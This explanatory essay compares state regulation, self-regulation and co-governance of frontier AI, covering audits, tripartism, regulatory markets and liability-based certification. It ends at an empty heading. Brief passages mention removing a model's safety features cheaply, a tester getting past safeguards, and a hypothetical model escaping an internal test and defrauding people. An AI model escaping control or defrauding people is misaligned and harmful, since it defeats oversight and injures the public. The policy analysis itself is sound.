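# Co-governance of frontier AI by the state, developers, auditors, researchers and civil society

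## Who controls frontier AI and why shared governance is proposed

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write, program, analyse data and carry out long tasks in many fields. A small number of private companies build them. Co-governance is a proposal for the state to share authority over those companies. The developers themselves, independent auditors, researchers and civil society would hold formal roles in defined parts of rule-making, checking or enforcement. Civil society means groups, such as consumer associations and charities, that belong to neither government nor business.

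Definitions of frontier AI differ. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) includes any general-purpose system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. Lawmakers have mostly used the amount of computing power that goes into training. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps, to identify models with "systemic risk". A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump rescinded in 2025, used 10<sup>26</sup>. Such thresholds work only as a first filter because, as *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung et al., 2024) points out, computing power is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

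Companies build nearly all the AI models near the frontier, however one defines it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 95 notable AI models for 2025. Companies alone produced 87 of them, and universities alone produced one. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. "Notable" is broader than "frontier", since a model can qualify by being influential or much cited, so the frontier group is smaller. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build several of the most resource-intensive models, and xAI, Meta and DeepSeek also appear in Epoch AI's count.

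Each of these companies decides largely on its own what to train, which data and how much computing power to use, how to test the result and whom to invite to test it. Brundage and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, most outside testers had only the access that ordinary users have. Those who got more worked under confidential contracts, and the developer could influence when they tested, what they looked at and what they published.

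The company then decides whether its own staff may use the model, sometimes long before a release or without one. According to Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, internal use can involve "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, permission to write experimental code, and the ability to launch training runs for the next model. Customers and journalists notice when a public product misbehaves, but they aren't there to notice when a model misbehaves inside the company.

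A company can choose how widely to release a model. It can host the model on its own servers, restrict it to chosen customers, widen access in stages, or publish the weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model, so that anyone can run it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists further safeguards, a halt to deployment, and recall as the options if the risk later looks unacceptable. A developer can switch off a model that it hosts but cannot recall weights that others have downloaded.

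Developers already face some outside oversight. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, require large developers to supply quarterly summaries about internal use. The EU's code of practice calls for a fresh assessment when the capabilities of a high-risk general-purpose model change materially. But the two state laws rely on the word "extensively" without defining it, and in the EU the provider decides which changes are material. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, still describe outside oversight of internal use as limited. Kwon and Casper note that in other dangerous industries, the government is involved earlier or more closely. US nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with live monitoring data, and drug companies submit trial protocols to the regulator before testing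 begins. By contrast, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, cite mapping work which found that AI regulators concentrate on deployment, operation and monitoring, after the developer has settled the design.

### Five functions of governance

Most debate about AI policy concerns the content of rules. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that law also has to build the institutions and processes that make and implement those rules. Co-governance is a proposal about these institutions and processes. The policy researcher Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, describes governing as setting rules, enforcing them, resolving disputes about how they apply, and holding violators accountable. Governing frontier AI also requires someone to find out what a model can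 do and what its developer has done, because outsiders can see little of either, and someone to decide whether to release the model. If enforcement and accountability count as one, that makes five functions, and the quickest way to understand any scheme is to see who performs each.

| Function | Pure state regulation | Pure self-regulation | Co-governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | Legislature or agency writes the rules | Company writes its own | State sets goals or minimum requirements; developers, experts and public groups help write the detail |
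| Checking | Government inspectors | Company staff, or testers the company picks | Accredited outside auditors under state supervision, often beside government testers |
| Deciding on release | Agency grants or refuses permission | Company executives | Company decides within legal conditions; an outside body may be able to delay or stop it |
| Enforcing | Agency and courts | Internal discipline and market pressure | State penalties, backed by auditors who can refuse certification or groups with a right to sue |
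| Hearing challenges | Courts and agency appeals | Company complaints desk, if there is one | A forum outside the company that owes affected people a reasoned answer |

The two pure columns are simplifications that few people defend in full. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), for instance, starts from the limits of both command-and-control regulation and excessive delegation to industry. The last column covers a family of schemes, and most of the disagreement among them is about the release row. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sketches a minimal, a more ambitious and a comprehensive version of outside review. A bad finding delays nothing under the minimal version, and even under the comprehensive one the company postpones only certain actions until it complies in key areas.

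The table omits consultation because it gives outsiders none of the five functions. A government can publish a draft rule, collect comments for sixty days and then do as it likes, without sharing any of these functions with the people who commented. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review that argues for giving affected people a share in decisions, describes a city council hearing in Texas where a speaker asked, at eleven at night in a nearly empty chamber, whether there would be an opportunity to weigh in. When the mayor replied that she was doing so now, she asked whether she was doing so with any power.

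The chapter borrows a three-part test from Julien Talpin, who writes on democratic innovations. Citizens must hold part of the decision-making authority, have some power over the agenda, and take part continuously over months or years, so a citizens' jury that meets once fails the test. Talpin's test is stricter than the general definition of co-governance because it concerns lay people. A state could license private auditors and, with some justification, call the result co-governance without giving the public any more power. *Scoping AI Governance* warns that when outsiders assume public bodies had meaningful input, the assumption gives industry's influence a "veneer of legitimacy", and an effort to reduce companies' power can end up increasing it.

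### Reasons for sharing power, and whom they favour

One argument for relying on developers is that they know most about their models and that only they can lead some safety work. Ball's list of such work includes checking training data for security vulnerabilities, making models resistant to manipulation, and watching for illicit requests. Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices. This supports giving developers a role in writing standards and a duty to do the work, but it is a much weaker reason to let them judge the result. Developers also create part of the knowledge gap by withholding information. They released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without the training code. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much developers disclose, rose from 37 to 58 between 2023 and 2024, according to Stanford HAI, and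 then fell to 40, according to Fudan University's commentary on the Stanford report. A legislature could close some of that gap by ordering disclosure. Developers also miss problems in their own models. According to Brundage and colleagues, government testers at the UK AI Security Institute and at CAISI, the US Commerce Department body that evaluates frontier models, found safety problems before release that the developers then addressed.

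Political institutions also move slowly compared with AI. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares them to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello. Amodei has an obvious interest in how AI law turns out, but the problem is real. Ball gives the example of several computing thresholds that lawmakers fixed before "reasoning" models appeared. These models gain much of their ability from a further round of training after the main one, and many of the thresholds would have missed models that were plainly at the frontier.

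The standard remedy is to legislate broad principles and let someone closer to the technology supply the detail, which again favours developers, though an expert standards body could also do this. Principles give companies less certainty than specific rules and cost more to enforce, so they place the heaviest demands on inexperienced regulators. Schuett and colleagues accept these drawbacks and recommend starting with principles under close oversight by regulators and third parties, urgently building regulatory capacity, and gradually moving towards rules. If they are right, a large role for developers in filling out the law is appropriate early on but should shrink as regulators learn.

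Another reason to involve independent auditors and researchers is the shortage of public expertise. Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments struggle to build and retain enough specialists and to keep pace with new kinds of model. The strength of this argument is open to doubt, because understaffing is partly a budget decision, and the British and American testing bodies show that a government can hire people who find real faults. Private auditors would also have to recruit from a small field. Brundage and colleagues list rapid growth in the number of audit providers, without a loss of quality, among their proposal's most urgent challenges. They also argue that private auditing keeps power over AI oversight from collecting in one institution, a benefit that would remain even if governments had generous budgets. Under their proposal, the state would still set minimum requirements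 for auditors' competence and independence, and punish negligent or misleading audits.

The main argument against leaving companies to govern themselves is that others may be harmed. A developer collects the revenue from a release, but strangers may bear much of the damage if criminals use the model for a cyberattack. Economists call such harm an externality. Schuett and colleagues add that the damage could exceed what the developer can pay, in which case the threat of a lawsuit deters too little. Competition makes the problem worse if each firm fears that caution will leave it behind its rivals. This is probably the strongest reason on the list for outside authority over developers. Taken alone, though, it supports regulation of any kind. An ordinary, well-staffed state agency would address these problems without a role for auditors or civil society.

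The last argument for shared governance is that the public should have a say. Schuett and colleagues hold that democratic governments ought to have a say in how companies develop and deploy frontier AI because it may change society so deeply. Few would dispute this, but a parliament can satisfy it by passing a law. Anyone who wants a formal role for affected people, or for the groups that speak for them, has to show that elections and ordinary lawmaking leave something out and that those groups really represent those people.

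### Democratic values and a conflict between them

Advocates of wider participation appeal to several distinct democratic values. Access means that people outside the company can get what they need to take part, such as a model, records or a hearing. Transparency means that they can see what developers and overseers decided and why. Participation means that they share in making the decision. Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must answer for a decision and bear the consequences if it was wrong. Contestability means that affected people can challenge a decision and obtain a reasoned answer or a remedy.

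An arrangement can serve one of these at the expense of another. For example, a developer might test whether its model can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. If it publishes everything, any biologist can check the method and dispute the conclusion, but readers also learn which of the model's suggestions worked. For reasons like this, developers already withhold details of how someone might misuse their models to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Brundage and colleagues propose the compromise that other sensitive industries use. A few auditors would see the full material, perhaps on the company's premises under a strict nondisclosure agreement. Boards and in some cases regulators would receive the complete report, and everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version.

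Auditors then get deep access only on the condition that public transparency is limited. Giving access to even a few people also carries risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Secrecy can also help a company hide an embarrassing result, so it matters who decides which details are too dangerous to publish. If the developer alone decides, the public loses accountability as well as transparency.

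### What an outside check can establish

People use "audit" loosely for several kinds of outside check. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British security think tank RUSI, defines a third-party evaluation as an assessment of a model's capabilities, safety properties or security by an organisation distinct from its developer. A compliance audit establishes whether the developer followed its own safety framework, meaning its written procedures for assessing and reducing severe risks. An adequacy assessment judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough, whatever the developer promised.

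In a hypothetical framework, a company promises to test whether each model can help with biological weapons before releasing it, and to hold back any model that scores above 50. An evaluator runs the test and reports that the model scored 43. A compliance auditor checks the records to confirm that the company ran the test before the release date and did not quietly raise the limit. An adequacy assessor asks why the limit is 50, whether the test resembles what a real attacker would attempt, and whether the safeguards would hold if the score understated the model's ability to help. The company could pass the compliance audit even if its test were far too lenient. If it wrote an excellent framework and then ignored it, an adequacy assessment limited to the document would not reveal that.

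Researchers define auditing differently. Homewood and colleagues call a compliance check a "review" when a company volunteers for it, and associate the word "audit" with legal obligations and more formal procedures. Brundage and colleagues use "frontier AI auditing" more broadly, to mean verifying a company's claims and evaluating its systems and practices against both outside standards and its own policies. They reported that nobody had carried out a full audit of this kind by December 2025, and that outside evaluators mostly tested what models could do and gave little attention to how companies managed risk. They did identify a few early steps, including a review by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. Developers have been cautious about how far outside assessment should go. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report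 on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the leading companies that belong to this industry body, treats outside assessments as a complement to internal safety processes, not a replacement.

The three checks also require different legal provisions. For an evaluation, access to the model may be enough. A compliance auditor needs internal records and the chance to question staff. An assessor of adequacy needs all of that and a standard that the developer did not write, so someone else must have the authority to set one.

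## The case for giving affected people a share in decisions

The participatory view is that the people who will have to live with such a standard should help set it. Its supporters doubt that elections and comment periods give those people enough influence, since officials make many of the important decisions after both are over. They want ordinary people, or groups that speak for them, to hold part of the authority for as long as the rules are in force.

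*Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation* begins with Pew Research Center figures showing that more than 80% of Americans think elected officials don't care what people like them think, and that seven in ten think ordinary people have too little influence over Congress. The chapter then looks for the same democratic instinct in the dispute over open AI models. A fully open system has a public model, code and training data, and most systems fall somewhere between fully open and fully closed. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI lists four freedoms for users: to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it.

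Opponents of open models worry about misuse. After Meta released its Llama 2 model, other developers published an "uncensored" version without the safety features. It supplied a recipe for dangerously spicy mayonnaise, which the original had refused to give. The research group Palisade estimated that removing the safeguards from even the biggest model cost around $200, and the same method would work for far more harmful requests. The chapter takes no side on whether AI should be open. It observes that many people want to protect open models despite the dangers, and infers that they want to spread power over AI widely.

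If so, open models are only one way to spread power, and lawmakers could also spread power over the rules. *The Digitalist Papers*, an essay collection, compares the present to the period when Americans were designing their constitution. The chapter borrows this comparison and argues that a technology that will affect everyone calls for new institutions in which everyone has a part. It proposes co-governance as that institution and points to places that already use it. In Porto Alegre, a Brazilian city of 1.3 million, more than 14,000 people a year took part in neighbourhood meetings and assemblies that decided how to spend over a tenth of the city's budget. The local legislature approved the result, and citizens' groups monitored how the city carried it out. The chapter credits the system with reducing corruption and capture, in which a public body serves the interests it oversees instead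 of the public.

The chapter's other examples are weaker. In Kentucky, a community liaison who had lived through a flood helped her neighbours get federal grants to rebuild. In England, partnership boards let the various groups involved in elder care be heard, "at least to some extent". These people gained better access to officials, but it isn't clear that they gained any authority, which the chapter's test of co-governance requires. The first examples from AI fall further short of that test. In 2024 a US agency asked for comments on open models, received 332, held two public events and based much of its report on what it heard. The agency was consulting the public, whereas the chapter presents co-governance as an extension of consultation.

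### From open models to shared rules

The chapter's evidence about what people want from open AI comes mostly from participants in the dispute, chiefly the Open Source Initiative and an opinion article in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. It cites no survey of the wider public on the question. Even a survey that found support for open AI wouldn't show that people want a share in decisions about it. Someone who downloads a model can use it as they like without anyone's consent, whereas a member of a citizens' assembly has one voice in a decision that binds everybody, including people who have downloaded the model. A programmer might support open models because they don't want any assembly, however democratic, to tell them what to run. The assembly might also vote to restrict open models. The chapter acknowledges that co-governance could produce rules that hold back innovation, but argues that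 the process would at least better reflect the interests of the people affected.

The participatory view can rest on a simpler argument, that people who bear a risk should help decide how much of it is acceptable. This argument doesn't depend on any view about open models. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) makes it about business regulation in general. Ayres and Braithwaite regard a say in decisions that affect one's life as good in itself, whether or not it improves the decisions.

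### From a city budget to a global technology

Most of the chapter's examples are local, but it addresses the objection that co-governance has to be local. It argues that a town should have a say in running its school because the school mainly affects the town. Local control is only a way to give a say to the people with most at stake, and with AI that means everyone. National rules could therefore count as co-governance if the public had a continuing share in making them.

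This is a reasonable answer to who ought to have a say. It is less convincing on whether they could use it well, because the practical benefits the chapter lists depend heavily on place. Residents improved water projects in Brazilian cities and irrigation in Taiwan, and the chapter attributes this to local knowledge that outsiders could acquire only at great expense. Living near a data centre does not tell people whether a model can help to design a pathogen. Nurses, teachers and the people who run a small hospital's computers do know how an AI failure would affect them, so they can probably contribute more on which harms matter and what protection they need than on how to test a model.

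Direct participation is also hard to scale. Just over 1% of Porto Alegre's residents took part each year. The same share would be more than 3 million people in the United States and more than 80 million worldwide. A frontier AI regulator would have to rely on small samples of citizens or on representatives. A national regulator also has no obvious way to give seats to the foreigners a model affects.

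### Tripartism

Ayres and Braithwaite rely on representatives. Their proposal, tripartism, adds a public interest group to the usual two parties, the regulator and the company, and gives it three powers:

- It receives all the information that the regulator has.
- It has a seat at the table when the regulator and the company negotiate.
- It can sue or prosecute under the regulatory law on the same terms as the regulator.

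Their simplest example is workplace safety. An elected union representative accompanies the inspector, asks questions at the closing meeting, receives the report, and can bring a case if the inspector won't. When they wrote, most Australian states had moved towards this arrangement, and Victoria had 14,000 safety representatives and 200 government inspectors.

Giving affected people a share in decisions is meant to keep the benefits of cooperation between regulators and companies while avoiding the capture that often comes with it. An inspector and a company who trust each other can fix problems without a legal fight, but the conditions that build trust also make it easier for the company to win the inspector over. Ayres and Braithwaite cite a study of 96 Australian agencies, which found that agencies were less likely to prosecute if they oversaw few companies in a single industry, if the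 same inspectors kept dealing with the same companies, and if many inspectors had come from the industry. A frontier AI regulator would probably meet all three conditions. The usual precautions are to rotate inspectors and limit their discretion, but these also make cooperation harder.

Ayres and Braithwaite analyse the problem as a game, starting from an example by the political scientist John Scholz. In the example, a regulator wants a factory to emit less sulphur and can enforce the rules flexibly or strictly. The factory can cooperate or evade the rules.

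| | Flexible regulator | Strict regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Company cooperates | 100 tons removed, at a cost of $2 million | 125 tons removed, at a cost of $4 million |
| Company evades | 50 tons removed, at a cost of $1 million | 75 tons removed, at a cost of $3 million |

The company saves money by evading and the regulator removes more sulphur by being strict, whatever the other does. In a single round they therefore end up with 75 tons removed at a cost to the company of $3 million, although both would prefer 100 tons at $2 million. If they expect to meet many times, each can get the better result by cooperating as long as the other does and retaliating when the other stops.

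Capture removes the regulator's reason to retaliate against a company that cheats. Measured on one scale, the payoffs to each side are, from best to worst, T (exploiting a cooperative opponent), R (mutual cooperation), P (mutual defection) and S (cooperating with an opponent who cheats). A public-minded regulator who overlooks cheating gets S, so it does better to retaliate and get P. If lobbying leads the regulator to give a weight α, between 0 and 1, to the company's payoff and 1 − α to its own, overlooking the cheating is worth αT + (1 − α)S to it. This exceeds P once α is greater than (P − S)/(T − S), and the company can then cheat without retaliation.

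A little capture can help by removing a regulator's reason to be harsh with a cooperative company. A regulator with α at one half gives the company's payoff the same weight as its own, so it values exploiting a cooperative company at (T + S)/2. By assumption, this average is below R, the payoff from mutual cooperation. Ayres and Braithwaite want regulators who care about companies' costs but still punish companies that cheat.

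Giving groups a right to enforce makes the harmful kind of capture more expensive. If any one of N groups can take the company to court, the company has to win over all of them as well as the regulator. If winning over each one costs L, the total rises from L to (N + 1)L, while the gain from cheating stays the same. Suppose cheating would save a company $10 million and winning over each party costs $3 million. The company comes out $7 million ahead if it only has to win over the regulator. If three groups can also enforce, it would have to spend $12 million, so it does better to comply.

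The calculation assumes that every group costs as much to win over as the regulator. Ayres and Braithwaite think this understates the protection, because some campaigners would refuse any offer, and they ask what company would be foolish enough to try to bribe the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. With frontier AI, the calculation might instead overstate the protection. A small charity may have only one person who understands the models, and a developer could hire that person.

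### Who the groups speak for

Ayres and Braithwaite accept that public interest groups can be captured by the firms they are meant to watch. Guardians appointed to watch the groups could be captured too, so Ayres and Braithwaite rely on competition. Rival groups, and rival leaders within each group, should be able to see the deals a representative makes and replace one who stops defending the public interest. Only groups with a democratic constitution would get any powers.

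Ayres and Braithwaite also consider the opposite worry, that zealous groups would rather fight than get a useful result. They expect that giving such groups a real role would moderate them, since people who can win concrete improvements have less need of symbolic victories. The evidence they cite suggests that weak groups are a bigger danger than zealous ones. In an American experiment with workplace safety committees, labour and management usually agreed quickly on what to fix, but in serious disputes the workers sometimes deferred to managers who gave no reasons. Ayres and Braithwaite conclude that weaker parties need public money for lawyers and technical advisers. They describe tripartism as a theory to test in particular industries, not a scheme ready for use.

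Critics find even this too hopeful. *Self-interest and responsive regulation*, a reply to the book, argues that it underrates the many subtle ways in which interest groups exert influence, so its proposals are unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare. Seifter (2016), in *Second-Order Participation in Administrative Law*, raises a problem that applies even to honest groups. Interest groups dominate public participation in US rule-making, yet the law includes almost no consideration of how this affects the value of that participation. A group may sincerely oppose a company and still speak mainly for its own donors or staff. This doesn't defeat tripartism, but before giving a group a seat, a legislature should ask whom it consults and how those people can remove its leaders.

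### The three powers in a safety audit

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. An auditor reports that the safeguards block nearly all forbidden requests, but one patient tester got past them in two days. The company offers to watch for suspicious accounts, and the regulator is inclined to accept. The law has given tripartite powers to an association of hospitals, whose members would be obvious targets for criminals using the model. The hospitals have a private interest, but Ayres and Braithwaite allow for that, suggesting, for instance, that car rental firms might be a suitable group to defend the quality of cars.

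The association reads the full audit and learns about the two-day break-in, which a public summary might have left out. In negotiations, it can propose something the other two hadn't considered, such as a month in which hospitals use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems before anyone else gets it. If the developer then releases the model without a safeguard that the law requires, and the regulator does nothing, the association can go to court.

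If the law only requires the developer to follow its own safety framework, the association could sue when the developer violates the framework, but not because the framework is too weak. Deciding who should see the regulator's information is harder. Ayres and Braithwaite would open it to every member of the group, so that members can check whether their representative has agreed to a deal that betrays their interests. But the information could include a method for defeating the safeguards, which no sensible regulator would send to thousands of hospital employees. The regulator could clear two or three representatives to read the full report, but the other members would then have to take their word for what it contained. Clearing people from several rival groups would restore some of the competition on which tripartism depends, but it would also increase the number of people who could leak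 the method.

### When collaboration works

Tripartism gives outsiders powers to use if talks fail. A separate literature covers whether the talks are likely to succeed. Its subject is collaborative governance, in which public agencies and outsiders make decisions together in a formal forum that aims for consensus. In *Collaborative Governance in Theory and Practice* (2008), Ansell and Gash reviewed 137 cases, many of them American and many of them disputes over natural resources. They had hoped to learn whether collaboration works better than other ways of governing, but very few of the studies had measured policy results. The conditions for success they identified are therefore conditions for working together, which doesn't guarantee good policy. Frontier AI meets only some of these conditions.

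| What helps collaboration | Frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Weaker parties have the means to take part, or someone supplies them | Not without outside funding. Developers hold the models, the records and much of the expertise |
| The parties need one another, or have nowhere else to go | Mostly not. A developer can release a model without civil society's agreement, and can lobby politicians if talks go badly |
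| The parties trust one another, or have time to build trust | Doubtful. Trust takes long and patient work, and new models appear every few months |
| All sides respect a leader or an honest broker | Possible. A government testing body might serve if campaigners and companies both trusted it |
| The parties must keep dealing with one another | Yes. The same few developers release model after model |
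| Early "small wins" are available | Yes, on modest tasks such as agreeing on a form for incident reports |

The most serious obstacle is that developers don't need the other parties. Ansell and Gash describe an attempt in Ontario to make policy collaboratively on job training and workplace health, which failed because firms had informal access to senior officials and could bypass the forum. They contrast it with a dispute in Nevada over a tortoise that the government had listed as endangered. After a court refused to overturn the listing, its opponents could no longer hope to win by suing, and collaboration succeeded.

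A government could put AI developers in a similar position by making a release depend on the forum's decision, or by threatening stricter rules if the talks broke down. Much of the participants' influence would then come from the state's power to compel. If companies had already captured the government, a forum would help little and might do harm by making the government's decisions look more popular than they were. American environmental groups have long suspected, for similar reasons, that collaborative governance favours industry.

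### Sharing power inside companies

A seat in the regulator's negotiations gives affected people little say in decisions that a company makes before the regulator hears of them, such as whether its staff may use a new model. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*, by Nathan Schneider, Divya Siddarth and Joal Stein, suggests ways to share power over these earlier decisions.

Some proposals would give employees more say in decisions. When the biotechnology firm Ginkgo Bioworks went public in 2021, it gave its staff a class of shares with ten times the votes of ordinary ones, and German companies have workers' representatives on their boards. Employees of an AI developer may know about risky internal use long before outsiders do. Schneider, Siddarth and Stein concede that employees often lack the information to make wider decisions, and that large financial rewards can pull them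 away from the public interest. For example, an engineer whose shares will jump in value when a model is released has a financial reason to oppose delaying it.

They propose a council of experts and ordinary people, with rotating membership, to which a company could refer its most contentious questions. The council might hold a seat on the company's board or have a contract like that of Meta's Oversight Board, a body of appointed experts. They leave open whether the council's decisions would bind the company, which determines whether the public could make decisions or only give advice. Even with a board seat, the council could be outvoted every time. They also propose "evaluation juries" to score how serious a worrying test result is, but specialists would fill them, so despite their name these juries would give lay people no power.

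Their remaining proposals would make it hard for a company to abandon its mission. A perpetual purpose trust can own a company and hold it to a stated aim, but investors are wary of such trusts, and frontier developers need a lot of capital. Anthropic has a related arrangement, a trust that selects part of its board. The Collective Intelligence Project calls this a promising early step but considers it unproven under pressure from shareholders. When investors objected, the online marketplace Etsy gave up its plan to become a public-benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose in its charter.

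A "golden share" would bind the company more firmly by letting an outside organisation block specified violations of the company's mission, whatever the board wanted. Of the proposals for sharing power inside a company, this comes closest to giving outsiders a veto over a release. But *Shared Code* would give the share to an organisation that holds the right values, and the public might have no say in choosing that organisation.

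## The case for private verifiers licensed by the state

Regulatory markets give power to private organisations that the government licenses, sets goals for and can put out of business. A golden share, by contrast, would give a veto to a private organisation that no public authority has to supervise. Gillian Hadfield, who works at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark first proposed regulatory markets for AI in 2019. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would have to buy the services that the scheme creates.

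A regulatory market works like this:

1. The government sets the outcomes it wants. An outcome can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety.
2. Private regulators, which may be businesses or nonprofits, apply for licences. Each has to show that its methods achieve the outcomes.
3. The law requires every company in the field to hire a licensed regulator. The company can choose which one, and can switch.
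4. The regulator sets requirements for its clients, checks that they comply and penalises them if they don't. Its powers come partly from its contract with the client and partly from the government.
5. The government audits the results. It can suspend, restrict or revoke the licence of a regulator that misses the outcomes.

Private regulators would compete on price and efficiency but not on safety, because the licence sets the level of safety they must deliver. Suppose two regulators keep money laundering at their client banks below the official limit, one by sending inspectors and the other with software that samples transactions automatically. The banks will prefer whichever costs less and disrupts them less, which gives the other regulator a reason to invent something better.

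Hadfield and Clark work through the example of someone using a frontier AI model to make a biological weapon. The government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed "red-teaming" company, which attacks models to find their flaws. A group of experts would decide which companies get a licence. At first they would apply only a general principle, that a company's testing should justify "high confidence" that attackers can't get dangerous help from the model. They would decide what counts as high confidence, re-examine the licensed companies often, and add more specific requirements or numerical targets as they learned.

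### Why a market might beat both state rules and self-regulation

Hadfield and Clark think that existing approaches fail in two ways. The first is a "technical deficit", a lack of operational detail. Soft-toy manufacturers in Canada know exactly what to test, because a toy fails the safety rules if its fabric, held at 45 degrees, catches fire within one second of touching a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. Western AI law has no comparable tests for words like "fair" or "robust", and statisticians have several measures of fairness that no system can satisfy all at once. China has gone further, with a standard that requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. But Hadfield and Clark note that nobody yet knows how this affects the models' quality and cost.

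Western governments have mostly left such details to private standards bodies, which leads to the second failure, a "democratic deficit". The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes its standards in committees of experts, most of whom work for the companies that will use them. Under its main standard for managing AI, a business must set objectives such as fairness and document its progress, but the business decides what fairness requires. The public also has to pay to read these standards. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen of them and had to agree not to show them to anyone.

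Private engineers have written good safety standards before, including an 1836 standard for steamboat boilers, but everyone agreed on the goal of preventing explosions. People disagree about how much discrimination by an algorithm is tolerable, or how much risk is worth taking for a useful model. Hadfield and Clark want a government that answers to voters to settle such questions. In a regulatory market, the government would choose the outcomes, and private regulators would look for the best ways to achieve them.

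Hadfield and Clark expect most of the benefit to come from investment. Society spends billions on making AI more capable and very little on tools for governing it, and they cite an estimate that only 2% of AI research concerns safety. If companies had to buy regulatory services, investors could back several rival methods and engineers could leave AI companies to start regulatory ones. They doubt that a government could develop these methods itself, even if it hired excellent engineers, because public bodies aren't built to take financial risks on new technology. That seems too sweeping, given that government testers have already found faults in frontier models, though the argument is more persuasive if it concerns the scale of what governments can do rather than their ability to do it.

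A market in regulators could also work across borders more easily than a treaty. In another of their examples, seven private regulators check facial recognition systems for bias. Three inspect the training data, three run statistical tests on the results, and one convenes panels of ordinary people to judge individual cases. A country that distrusts panels can refuse to license the seventh regulator without persuading any other country to do the same. A company hires a regulator licensed in the countries where it wants to sell. The United States and China could each use the system without agreeing on a common technical standard.

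### Why frontier AI is a hard case for a market

The scheme works best where the government can count failures. If the cars under one regulator crash too often, officials can see this in the accident figures and revoke that regulator's licence. But they can't wait for a pandemic to find out which red-teaming company did poor work. In the biological weapons example, the experts therefore have to assess a company's methods to decide whether its testing deserves confidence. This takes much of the technical knowledge that government lacks, and that lack was a reason for creating the market. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still have to recruit more experts, and claim only that the market might reduce the number.

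The small number of developers is also a problem. Hadfield and Clark point out that a government might supervise five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 AI companies. With frontier AI, there may be no more companies than regulators, so most of that advantage disappears. They also warn that competition is hard to sustain if only two or three companies develop a given kind of AI, since each regulator needs several clients that it could lose to rivals. A regulator with only three possible clients may find it very hard to be strict with any of them.

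The most obvious objection to the scheme is that companies will pick the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge the risk that regulators will "skimp on performance to win the business of targets". Their main safeguard is a government that measures results and is willing to revoke licences. They also expect regulators to report rivals who cheat, and suggest limits on market share. But they want companies to be able to switch regulators easily, because competition depends on it, and this would also let companies threaten to leave.

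Hadfield and Clark draw two warnings from history. Before the 2008 financial crisis, investors relied on the judgments of private credit rating agencies, but no government body formally oversaw the agencies and the law shielded them from liability for their errors. The US Federal Aviation Administration had a duty to oversee Boeing's safety work on the 737 MAX, but it had too little money to do so well, as government inspectors had repeatedly reported before two of the aircraft crashed. They conclude that private regulators need well-funded public supervision, and that no market can make up for a government that doesn't want to regulate.

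### Ball's voluntary version

Ball names Hadfield and Clark's paper as one of the main sources for his proposal, but he drops the duty to buy, so a frontier developer could choose whether to join. A private body would publish safety and security standards, audit the developer once a year, and certify it if it met the standards. The certificate would cover the whole company, including its internal processes and the models it uses only internally, because Ball thinks individual models change too quickly to be a good basis for regulation.

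Developers would join because certification would protect them from some lawsuits. In American law, a tort is a wrongful act that injures a person or damages their property, and the victim can sue for compensation. A certified developer would be immune from tort claims over harm that other people caused by misusing its models. The immunity would have several limits:

- It would not apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
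- It would not cover harm from the company's own use of a model, for example if a model escaped from an internal test and began defrauding people.
- It would not affect claims under statutes such as civil rights and consumer protection law.

The government would keep the power to license private bodies, investigate them and close them down. Ball would give this job to a commission that included the heads of relevant agencies and outside experts. The commission would have no broad power to make rules, so that politicians couldn't gradually give it other aims. Hadfield and Clark would have the state choose the outcomes from the start. Ball would let private bodies write the standards and suggests that lawmakers could set numerical targets later, once they had data on real harms.

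Ball's answer to the race towards leniency is that if the commission revokes a private body's licence, every developer that the body certified loses its protection. Suppose companies A and B both choose the most relaxed certifier on the market, and the commission revokes its licence after B's model causes a disaster. A is then exposed to lawsuits too, even if it did nothing wrong, so both companies have a reason to avoid a certifier with a poor reputation. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and wants the commission to use it only for serious misconduct. But there are so few frontier developers that one revocation could strip protection from half the industry at once. The commission might hesitate to do that, and a certifier with several large clients might count on this.

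### The argument over lawsuits

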